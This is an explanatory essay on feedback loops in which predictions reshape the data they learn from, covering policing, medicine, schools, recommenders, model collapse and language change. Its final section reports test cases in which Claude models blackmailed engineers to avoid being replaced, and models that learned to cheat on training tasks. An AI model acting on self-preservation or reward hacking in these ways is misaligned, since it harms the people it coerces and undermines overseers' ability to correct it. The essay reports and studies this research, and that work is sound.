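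The estimate of drug use is open to question, because people don't always use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that published a summary of the work, defends the estimate in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. About 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which the group considers more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate, because the algorithm would make even representative records unrepresentative. PredPol has defended its product by pointing out that the algorithm uses no data on race, but the urn also produces lopsided patrols without such data.

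Neither study observed a police force using the software. The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent empirical reviews, because the companies had not released their raw data. The models also hold crime rates fixed, but real patrols may deter crime, which would reduce the number of crimes police discover and weaken the loop. A field test would need to compare police records with a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a victim survey, to see whether the two diverge after a department adopts the software.

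### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a prediction model by how well it ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or improves, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

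In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre has given palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and treats only the patients most likely to survive that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

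Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 patients of each type. With radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, only 20 in the fast-growing group do. After the centre adopts the model, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

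The formal result assumes that doctors used to treat everyone or no one, that the model splits patients into two groups and doctors now treat only one of them, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in AUC shows whether the gap between the groups has widened or narrowed. Whether that is good depends on the old policy and on which patients the model selects.

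| Patients selected for treatment | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with good prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the common case in which doctors start giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. If the drug works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be ending a successful programme.

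Calibration reveals more, but it can't distinguish harm from benefit either. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of them now survive, so a calibration check would show a change. A model that stays calibrated after deployment is useless for deciding whom to treat because, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

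Retraining would remove even this warning, because the new model would correctly predict 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The new records would include no such patients who had received radiotherapy, so no one could tell from them that radiotherapy would have saved another 20 in every 100.

The paper uses no patient data. Its numerical experiments show that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects, but not how often hospitals use such models. The policy is realistic because doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. To find out whether a model harms patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

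### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, scoring pupils in grades 6 to 9 on more than 40 features, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that each school received a list twice a year with a green, yellow or red label beside each pupil's name. The state did not tell schools how to act on the labels and kept no systematic record of what they did.

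*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the system using nearly a decade of its data and models. A score cutoff lets researchers compare people just above and just below it, a comparison that altered answers spoiled in Colombia. Farina and Perdomo cite the Wisconsin study as showing that pupils whose predicted chance of graduating fell just below the cutoff were more likely to graduate than those just above it.

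We would expect a jump in that direction if schools gave extra help to the pupils with warning labels. But Farina and Perdomo don't say how large the jump is, and without records of the help, nobody can check whether the help caused it. The evidence that the system raised graduation is therefore suggestive at best. The missing records would also be a problem for retraining, since a pupil who graduated because of extra help looks the same in the data as one who was never at risk.

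The study's main conclusion is that individual scores may add little even if they are highly accurate and schools have effective ways to help. Dropping out in Wisconsin depends heavily on where a pupil goes to school. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts predict dropout just as reliably as individual scores because the state is so segregated.

Helping whole schools might be enough. If two schools have 100 pupils each, and 40 will drop out of the first and 5 out of the second, a programme for everyone at the first school reaches 40 of the 45 who need it. With a perfect score for each pupil, the state could reach only five more, though it would need 45 places instead of 100. Helping whole schools therefore makes most sense when help is cheap to extend to everyone, as with better teaching, and less sense when each place is expensive. Funding by school doesn't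 remove the feedback, since a school that improves may lose its funding, but the state would at least know which schools it had helped.

### Job training in Germany

Employment agencies in several countries predict which job seekers will be out of work for a long time and offer training to those at highest risk. If the training helps them find jobs sooner, the predictions turn out to be wrong. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on people who have already reacted to predictions will work for everyone else.

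Rodemann and colleagues use German labour-market records to illustrate their mathematical results. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within two weeks. They treat these changes as reactions to a model's predictions. They then calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that a retrained model's average loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than 0.3. Of this, 0.29 comes from the 3 per cent of people whose data changed and 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. The margin is wide, since assigning everyone a 50 per cent risk would give a loss of 0.69 on the same scale.

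The records don't contain the predictions that caseworkers or models made at the time, so the 1,816 changes don't measure the effect of prediction. People's records can change in the first two weeks of unemployment for many other reasons. Rodemann and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration and say a real application would need a history of predictions, which is usually unavailable.

In a separate simulation with 41,585 people, they assign between 1 and 50 per cent of job seekers to training, starting with those at highest risk, and assume that everyone who receives training finds work. The more people the agency trains, the higher the upper limit on the next model's error. They call this a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. The actual error need not rise with the limit, which assumes very little about how people react. An agency that recorded who had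 received training could probably learn more than the limit suggests.

In the policing models, the evidence changes because recorded crime stops tracking actual crime, which stays the same. In the other cases, the category's membership changes because patients die, pupils graduate or job seekers find work. That change also corrupts the evidence if the next model's developers don't know who received treatment or help. Wisconsin is the only case where real outcomes appear to vary with a prediction, and the cause is uncertain. None of these studies follows a working system from its predictions, through the records they altered, to a retrained model that is worse as a result.

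## Do recommender systems change tastes and interests, or only follow them?

A recommender system picks a few songs, videos or posts for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. It often retrains on data that its earlier versions influenced, and the company running it can test that influence by randomly giving users different rankings. The loop has five steps:

1. A model scores the items for a user and ranks them.
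2. The user sees the top of the list and little else.
3. She clicks on some of what she sees.
4. The service logs her clicks.
5. The service retrains the model on the log, and the new model ranks the items for her next visit.

The log records what the user chose from the lists she saw, without showing what she would have chosen from other lists, so it is a poor guide to whether her taste has changed.

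### Three explanations for the same log

Suppose jazz makes up 20 of a listener's 100 plays on a music service in January and 40 of 100 in June. She may have come to like jazz more. Or her taste may be the same, and the service may have moved jazz to the top of her list. Musicians may also have noticed that the service ranks jazz highly and released more of it, so that she now finds more jazz she likes.

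All three explanations fit the log. To tell them apart, the service could let her choose from a randomly ordered list, first of only January's catalogue and then of June's. The table gives the number of jazz plays per 100 in each case.

| What changed | Ordinary June log | Random order, January's catalogue | Random order, June's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the ranking | 40 | 20 | 20 |
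| Only the supply | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Fybish and Susnjak note that different types of feedback loop can occur together, so the changes may be mixed. A new taste may also fade. To find out whether it lasts, the service would have to stop promoting jazz and repeat the test some months later.

Researchers can see people's choices narrow in real logs without being able to tell why. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that the site recommended a narrower range of films over time and that users engaged with a narrower range too. The paper also cites a 2015 study of Facebook, which found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

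### Simulated users

In a simulation, researchers know the users' tastes because they set them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user chose one item she hadn't chosen before, based on how much she expected to like it and its place in the list. The weight for place n was n<sup>−0.8</sup>, so she chose the second item over the first only if she expected to like it at least 74 per cent more.

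Chaney and colleagues compared a popularity ranking and three personalised methods with a random ranking and an ideal one based on the users' true tastes. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users who have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third.

Similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking when the model trained only once, but the difference then disappeared. When the model retrained every round, every method except the random ranking made similar users' choices more alike than their tastes justified. This did not make users like their choices any better, and the users who benefited least from the system generally had the most homogenised choices.

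Chaney and colleagues report that the results held for other ways of weighting an item's place in the list. But their simulated users never tire of a type of item and must choose something every round. Because they also kept users' tastes fixed, the simulation shows only that the feedback loop can change what users choose without changing what they like.

Jiang and colleagues assume the opposite, that clicking changes what people like. In their simulation, μ is a user's interest in an item, and she clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−μ</sup>), which is 50 per cent when μ is 0 and 73 per cent when μ is 1. In the self-reinforcing case, each click raises μ by a small amount, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount. An interest of 1 therefore rises 73 per cent of the time and falls 27 per cent. An interest of −1 rises 27 per cent of the time and falls 73 per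 cent, so both tend to move further from zero.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it began. In their simulations of 5,000 rounds, recommenders given the user's exact interests produced extreme interests faster than those that had to learn them from clicks. Random recommendations took the longest but also produced extreme interests eventually. They propose continually adding new items so that the service need not show any one item indefinitely.

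In this model, repetition raises a listener's interest, so the model doesn't fit someone who is sick of a song by the fiftieth play. The simulation shows what happens if interests reinforce themselves, but finding out whether they do requires experiments on people.

### How much rankings change clicks

*Performative Power* defines a platform's power over its participants as the largest average change it could cause in them:

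P = sup<sub>f∈F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u∈U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))].

Here U is the set of participants and F is the set of actions the platform could take, such as adopting a different ranking. Participant u's current data are z(u), and they would be z<sub>f</sub>(u) if the platform took action f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and "sup" is the largest value that any action in F can reach or approach.

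The investigator chooses what to measure, which could be the hours viewers spend on a genre or the length or type of creators' videos. Changes in opposite directions do not cancel out. If a new ranking led half the viewers to watch an extra hour of jazz a week and the other half an hour less, total viewing would stay the same, but the platform's power would be at least one hour.

The effect of any one ranking is a lower bound on P, so an investigator doesn't have to try them all. *Performative Power* takes such a bound from an earlier study of search advertising. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per viewing, which is 21 per cent of the second slot's click rate.

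Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment to measure this power for search engines. They asked 85 people to install a browser extension that randomly rearranged some of their search results before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the Google results page | Effect on clicks |
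|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | Its share of clicks falls from 43 to 24 per cent |
| Top result moves down two places | Its share falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moves down one place | It loses 39 per cent of its clicks |
| Top result moves down one place, with adverts and shopping boxes added | It loses 66 per cent of its clicks |

In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A model retrained on those clicks would tend to keep whatever order it started with, so the researchers describe the rankings as close to performatively stable. Relevance also mattered, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top place than other results did when the extension moved them there.

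The European Commission's case against Google prompted the experiment. In 2017 the Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results and displaying its own prominently. To apply the measured effects to such a rival, suppose that 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, and that 70 per cent of those arrive when the rival's site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page can take away 53 per cent of the clicks on those two results, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the rival's traffic.

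The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to other users. The 66 per cent figure is the least certain, because it comes from the 3 per cent of clicks that were on pages where Google would normally show a shopping box. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places, which makes the main finding more credible.

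This is strong evidence that rankings change choices, but it doesn't show whether they change tastes, because the extension randomised each search separately and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that a rearranged page would not affect how people behaved in later searches.

### Political opinions after minutes and after weeks

Experiments on political content come closer to testing whether people's views change, because researchers can ask about them afterwards. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website built to look like YouTube. The researchers varied how partisan the site's recommendations were. According to Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes and then answered questions about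 their views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect.

This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect but weaker evidence about years of viewing, because an effect too small to detect after one session could still matter if it built up over hundreds. In a 2023 version of the work, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

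A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find a change. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithmic feed selects posts that users are likely to engage with, including posts from accounts they don't follow. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts they follow, in order of time. The sample was 46 per cent Democrats and 21 per cent Republicans, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026).

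Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed on X became more active and moved towards conservative positions. Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, puts the shift in policy priorities at 4.7 percentage points, or about five in every hundred people who switched. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that views also changed on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

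The accounts people follow may explain the difference. According to a summary by Fabio Giglietto, the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after they turned the algorithm off. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, 5 of them run by conservative activists, and follows ten more activists while using the algorithmic feed. If she then returns to the chronological feed and all the accounts post equally often, a quarter of the posts she sees will come from activists, up from a tenth before.

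In the model of a population with memory, an old recommender's effect fades a little each round, but a list of followed accounts stays the same until the user edits it. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. Earlier experiments, including a collaboration with Meta, found little evidence that returning users to a chronological feed changed their political attitudes. According to Nature Asia, those studies could not establish whether the algorithm had shaped users' views before the experiments began.

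Gauthier and colleagues have stronger evidence for the seven-week shift than for their conclusion that first exposure to X's algorithm has persistent effects. They randomised the feed people used during the experiment, but not the one they had used before it. People who started on the algorithmic feed may have differed in other ways from those who started on the chronological one, and this could explain part of the difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. Policy priorities may also reflect what someone has read recently, so a shift after seven weeks needn't be a lasting change in values.

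The shift could go in a different direction elsewhere, because it depends on what the algorithm promotes and which accounts users can follow. But the experiment shows that a recommender can influence opinions as well as clicks. It is still uncertain whether that influence lasts after the feed changes back, and tastes in music or film may not develop the way political opinions do.

### Genres and interest groups

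A recommender can also affect the categories that people and companies use to describe tastes, such as "jazz" or "jazz fans". In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks on the algorithmic feed changed some opinions associated with Republicans but had no detectable effect on partisanship, including who identified as Republican. If some of the people who changed their minds were not Republicans, those opinions became slightly weaker evidence of party membership.

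The feedback loop can make interest groups look more distinct than they are. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, retraining made similar users' choices more alike while their tastes stayed the same. A researcher who grouped users by their choices would find tighter groups than their tastes justified. A company might then mistake these groups for natural audiences and design products for them, giving users another reason to make the same choices.

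Many recommenders form their categories without labels. In matrix factorisation, one of the methods in the simulation, the model represents each user and each item by a list of numbers and predicts a user's interest from how well the two lists match. One of those numbers might measure something like a taste for jazz, even though no item was labelled as jazz. Chaney and colleagues point out that if engineers refit such a model from scratch, it may be hard to interpret the numbers consistently from one version to the next. The engineers can instead hold the items' numbers fixed and update only the users', but the method may then no longer be guaranteed to settle on a solution. An "interest group" can therefore change between versions even if the listeners' tastes stay the same.

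Creators can change a genre through what they make and how they label it. *Performative Power* gives the example of creators adjusting the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher, and Chaney and colleagues mention that Amazon and Netflix use customer behaviour data to decide what to produce. Neither paper measures how large this effect is. If musicians tag old recordings as jazz to gain listeners, the tag becomes weaker evidence of what a track sounds like. If they record more jazz, the genre grows. If listeners start to call whatever the service plays under that tag "jazz", the genre's definition has changed.

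The search and feed experiments could not detect such changes, because they varied what individual users saw and not the incentives creators faced. A musician whose tracks rank higher for a few hundred users has little reason to change what she records. To test for an effect on genres, a service would need to vary the ranking for whole markets that have their own musicians, and wait long enough for them to release new work. It would also need listeners outside the service to judge what counts as jazz, since the service's own tags could change along with the music.

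## What happens when generative models learn from a culture they have already influenced?

Unlike recommenders, which retrain on clicks, language models train on text, much of it from the web. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more and more of that text has come from language models or people who use them. Farina and Perdomo therefore list language modelling among the areas where performative feedback occurs.

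A model can influence later models in two ways. Its output can enter their training data directly, or people can read the output, change how they speak and write, and then produce text that enters the training data. Removing all machine-written text from the training data would prevent the first kind of influence but not the second.

### Models trained on model output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two stages of model collapse, which can happen on the first route. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often has much less variety. Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, but imperfect training methods and models that can't represent the data exactly also contribute.

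Suppose one recipe in 1,000 on the web is for a certain regional dish, and a model trains on 1,000 recipes chosen at random. The chance that none of them is for that dish is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37 per cent. The model then writes 1,000 recipes at random, with each dish as likely to appear as it was in the training data, and the next model trains only on those. Once the dish is missing from a sample, it can't come back. If the first sample contains one recipe for it, the chance that the next contains none is again 37 per cent. The chance that the dish has disappeared is 53 per cent by the second sample and 84 per cent by the tenth. For a dish that starts at one recipe in 100, the chance of disappearing by the tenth sample is 18 per cent.

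Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a data set of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round, performance declined only slightly.

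Rare cases can also disappear because of how developers generate text. A low "temperature" makes a model produce the most likely words more often than they appear in its training data. At a temperature of one half, the model squares each probability and rescales the results. If people use a phrase 10 per cent of the time and a synonym the other 90, the model uses the phrase 1.2 per cent of the time. If a second model trains on that output and uses the same setting, the figure falls to 0.015 per cent. A larger sample doesn't prevent this loss, because chance doesn't cause it.

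### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

In the recipe example, each generation of text replaces the last. Web pages don't disappear when a developer finishes training a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement with accumulation, where each model trains on the original data and everything generated since.

They prove their main result for linear regression, where each model fits a line to data from the previous one and random noise enters at every step. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. Under accumulation, the *i*-th batch makes up one *i*-th of the data, so its noise moves the line one *i*-th as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first model's error. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which developers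 discard the old data but generate a larger batch each time.

| Generation | Newest batch only | Newest batch only, growing in size | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The urn model of policing settles for a similar reason. It keeps every old ball, so each new one matters less.

The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with between 9 and 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The error rose with each generation under replacement, but stayed level or fell under accumulation. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data came from a model.)

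With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The models still produced both men and women, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. A model can therefore lose the less common features of its data even while its average error stays under control. Accumulation also protects only partly against a low temperature. In the example of the two synonyms, the rarer phrase would fall from 10 per cent of the accumulated text to 5.6 per cent and then to 3.9 per cent.

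Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

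The definitions also imply different timescales. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 recipes drawn from 1,000 equally common dishes, and each generation of recipes replaces the last. About 37 per cent of the dishes are missing from the first sample and 84 per cent from the tenth, but it takes roughly 2,000 generations for only one dish to remain. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with as much text as the web contains, developers could train trillions of models before they noticed the onset of total collapse. They expect average error to stay under control and models to lose some rare cases, but they consider it unknown how many will be lost and how quickly.

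Other research is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one finding that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and other work arguing that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still treats collapse as a practical risk wherever developers repeatedly reuse synthetic data.

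Most of the theory follows a single chain of models, each learning from the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that thousands of models share the same sources of text and contaminate one another's data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses a network of models and finds that synthetic data is not harmful in itself. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources, but it collapses if a model with no stable source influences it, directly or through other models.

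The quality of the sources therefore matters more than the percentage of synthetic text. Runaway decline looks unlikely for a developer who keeps old human text and filters new text carefully. The loss of rare cases is harder to rule out, and average error is a poor way to detect it.

### Scientific prose

In model collapse, the training data change while the world that the models describe stays the same. On the second route, human language changes. Written text is ambiguous evidence of this, because an author may have pasted in a chatbot's words without adopting them.

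Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating deaths in the Covid pandemic. For each word in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they projected the trend from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024 and compared the projection with actual use. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. They found 379 unusually common words related to style rather than content, and the excess implied that a language model had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. The four main Covid words had a peak excess of 6.9 per cent by the same measure.

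*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) improved the estimate. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, when the expected share was 33 per cent. The gap implies that models had processed at least 17 per cent of abstracts. But a third of the abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so a model could have added it only to the other 67 per cent. This raises the minimum to 0.17/0.67, or 25 per cent.

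With larger groups of words, the estimate for that month rises to 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers. These figures include papers that models only lightly edited. They also depend on a trend that ended in 2022, and authors may since have picked up the words that models overuse or learned to avoid them. Surveys give the estimates some support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70 per cent of respondents reported using language models for help with writing.

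The same study found that scientific English had become more uniform. Papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used to be much less likely than papers from English-speaking countries to contain any of 251 style words that models favour. By 2025, the difference had almost disappeared. Models had helped with an estimated 72 per cent of the first group's papers that year and 37 per cent of the second's. Some of this uniformity may be welcome, because it reduces a disadvantage for authors who write in a second language.

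Scientists can use similar vocabulary without having similar ideas. Two biologists, for example, can both call different findings "crucial". Some researchers predict a "knowledge collapse", in which the range of ideas keeps shrinking, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes this as a recent theory. Testing the theory would require measuring how much writers' arguments differ, preferably after randomly assigning some writers to work with an AI assistant.

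### Spontaneous speech

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted a model's words, provided they aren't reading aloud. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks at machine learning conferences. But speakers often prepare such talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot.

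Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used software to select 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which has since been extended to podcasts from as late as April 2026. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined data on unrelated words whose use had followed the same path as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44 per cent more often than this estimate (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, while use fell slightly in sports podcasts.

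Other words that ChatGPT favours also became more common. Of the 36 it favoured most strongly, 28 increased, and the median peak was about 50 per cent above the estimate. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no such change. These words make up little of anyone's speech, but the timing and the pattern across words are strong evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

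An experiment with 496 people showed how a chatbot could influence the language that later models learn from. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed the chatbot's choice of words. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

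Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the estimate, by 15 per cent in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent in a general sample. By then, people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of machine writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. Because both happened at about the same time, the podcasts can't show how much each contributed to the decline. If speakers avoided the word because others had labelled it "AI-sounding", this was a small looping effect. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common.

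Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data. Suppose people use one of two synonyms 10 per cent of the time, and a model trained on their language uses it 1.2 per cent of the time at a temperature of one half. People then move a tenth of the way towards the model, so their use falls to 9.1 per cent, and the next model trains only on what people now say. After ten rounds, people use the word less than 4 per cent of the time, although no model has trained on machine-written text. The history of "delve" suggests that people may resist such a change once they notice it, but few participants in the experiment noticed.

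### What models learn about AI

Training text also contains descriptions of AI systems, including science fiction, news reports and research on how such systems could go wrong. Telling a model "You are an AI assistant" may prompt it to behave as those descriptions suggest. Researchers fear that models could act against their developers' intentions as a result, and call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

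Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four language models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's.

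The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing an imaginary situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A typical question asked whether a model designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Some questions came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. Others came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents to match those.

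| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The good examples had a large effect, including on the textbook questions, while the bad ones raised misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Random choices would score 50 per cent, so this rise may reflect less consistent answers rather than a stronger tendency to misbehave. The filtered model's lower scores suggest that ordinary text about AI does some harm, but the filter also removed neutral discussion.

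Before releasing a model, developers normally train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training and then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model that had seen good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model that had seen extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The early examples may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, removing every story about dangerous AI could be counterproductive.

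The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Training was too expensive to repeat, so the study couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. The models are far smaller than leading systems, and choosing between two written options differs from acting over many steps with real tools.

Anthropic has reported similar benefits in its much larger Claude models. Its *Teaching Claude why* describes training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Both improved Claude's behaviour on tests very unlike the training material. In earlier tests involving a fictional company, some Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being replaced, up to 96 per cent of the time. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*,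 the company believes this behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It also says its models have never blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5. The improvement shows that training can suppress the behaviour, but it doesn't show that internet text about evil AI caused it.

Descriptions of AI may also affect "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way starts to misbehave in others. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behaviour in general prevented the wider misalignment. Examples of good AI behaviour did not prevent it in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Teaching a model what a particular act means may therefore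 matter more here than giving it a flattering picture of AI.

These experiments cover only half of the loop, from text about AI to a model's behaviour. In the other half, people write about what models do, and later models learn from their accounts. News reports about Claude's blackmail, for example, could end up in its successors' training data. To measure the effect, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on text about AI from before such reports appeared and the other on text from after. They would need to match the amount of text and the balance of good and bad examples, so that any difference came from the reports about real systems.

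## Do natural abstractions stay natural when an optimiser reshapes its environment?

A neural network trained to predict text or images develops its own internal variables, which need not match human concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many of them will match anyway. On this view, there is a limited set of useful summaries of the world, such as the temperature of a gas or the species of a tree, and very different minds will come to use them because they are the easiest way to make correct predictions.

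If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, researchers who want to know what an AI system has learned can search its network for a variable that corresponds to a human concept and expect to find one. Otherwise, the network's counterpart of "honest" or "safe" may agree with the human concept on every test but differ from it elsewhere.

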